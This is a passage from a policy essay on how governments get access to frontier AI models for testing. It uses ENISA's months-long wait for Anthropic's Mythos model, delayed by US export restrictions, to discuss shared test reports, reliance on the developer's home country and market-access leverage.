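Getting access to a model can take months, as a recent case shows. On 1 June 2026, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that Anthropic would let the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, test its Mythos model. The two sides then had to agree on how to keep the access secure, according to Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*. MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026) reports that a month later, the European Commission confirmed that ENISA still had no effective access after the US export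 restrictions. Testing started in September, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. Even then, ENISA did not have the latest version, 5.1, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*.

A shared report could have helped here, because the UK institute had tested an early version of Mythos months before. In June, CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026) cited the institute's finding that the model completed more than 70% of expert-level cybersecurity tasks. European officials could use that result while ENISA waited, but they had no say in the questions, and the result was for an earlier version of the model.

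**Dependence on the developer's home country.** The US export restrictions partly caused ENISA's delay. In the worked example, a similar order could shut out both the institute abroad and the one that checks the results. The report would then rest on a single tester, based in the country with the greatest interest in the developer's success. The other governments could refuse to treat it as a joint report, but they would still lack the evidence.

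*Safer together* warned before the network's first meeting that political shifts could end cooperation between institutes, which would harm any institute that relied on its partners in a critical area. Governments can reduce this risk by keeping some testing capacity of their own and practising on open models, which no foreign government can easily withdraw once people have downloaded them. This does not help with a closed model that is more capable than any open one.

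The other reply is to use market access as leverage. A Commission spokesperson said the EU would make sure it got access to Mythos, if needed, once the AI Office had its enforcement powers in August 2026, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. The EU market may be large enough for this threat to influence a developer, but a developer cannot share a model if its own government forbids it. Smaller countries lack even that leverage. Belfield's plan to make chip imports conditional on certified regulation would not help them either, because it would put pressure on countries that import chips, and the United States controls much of the supply.
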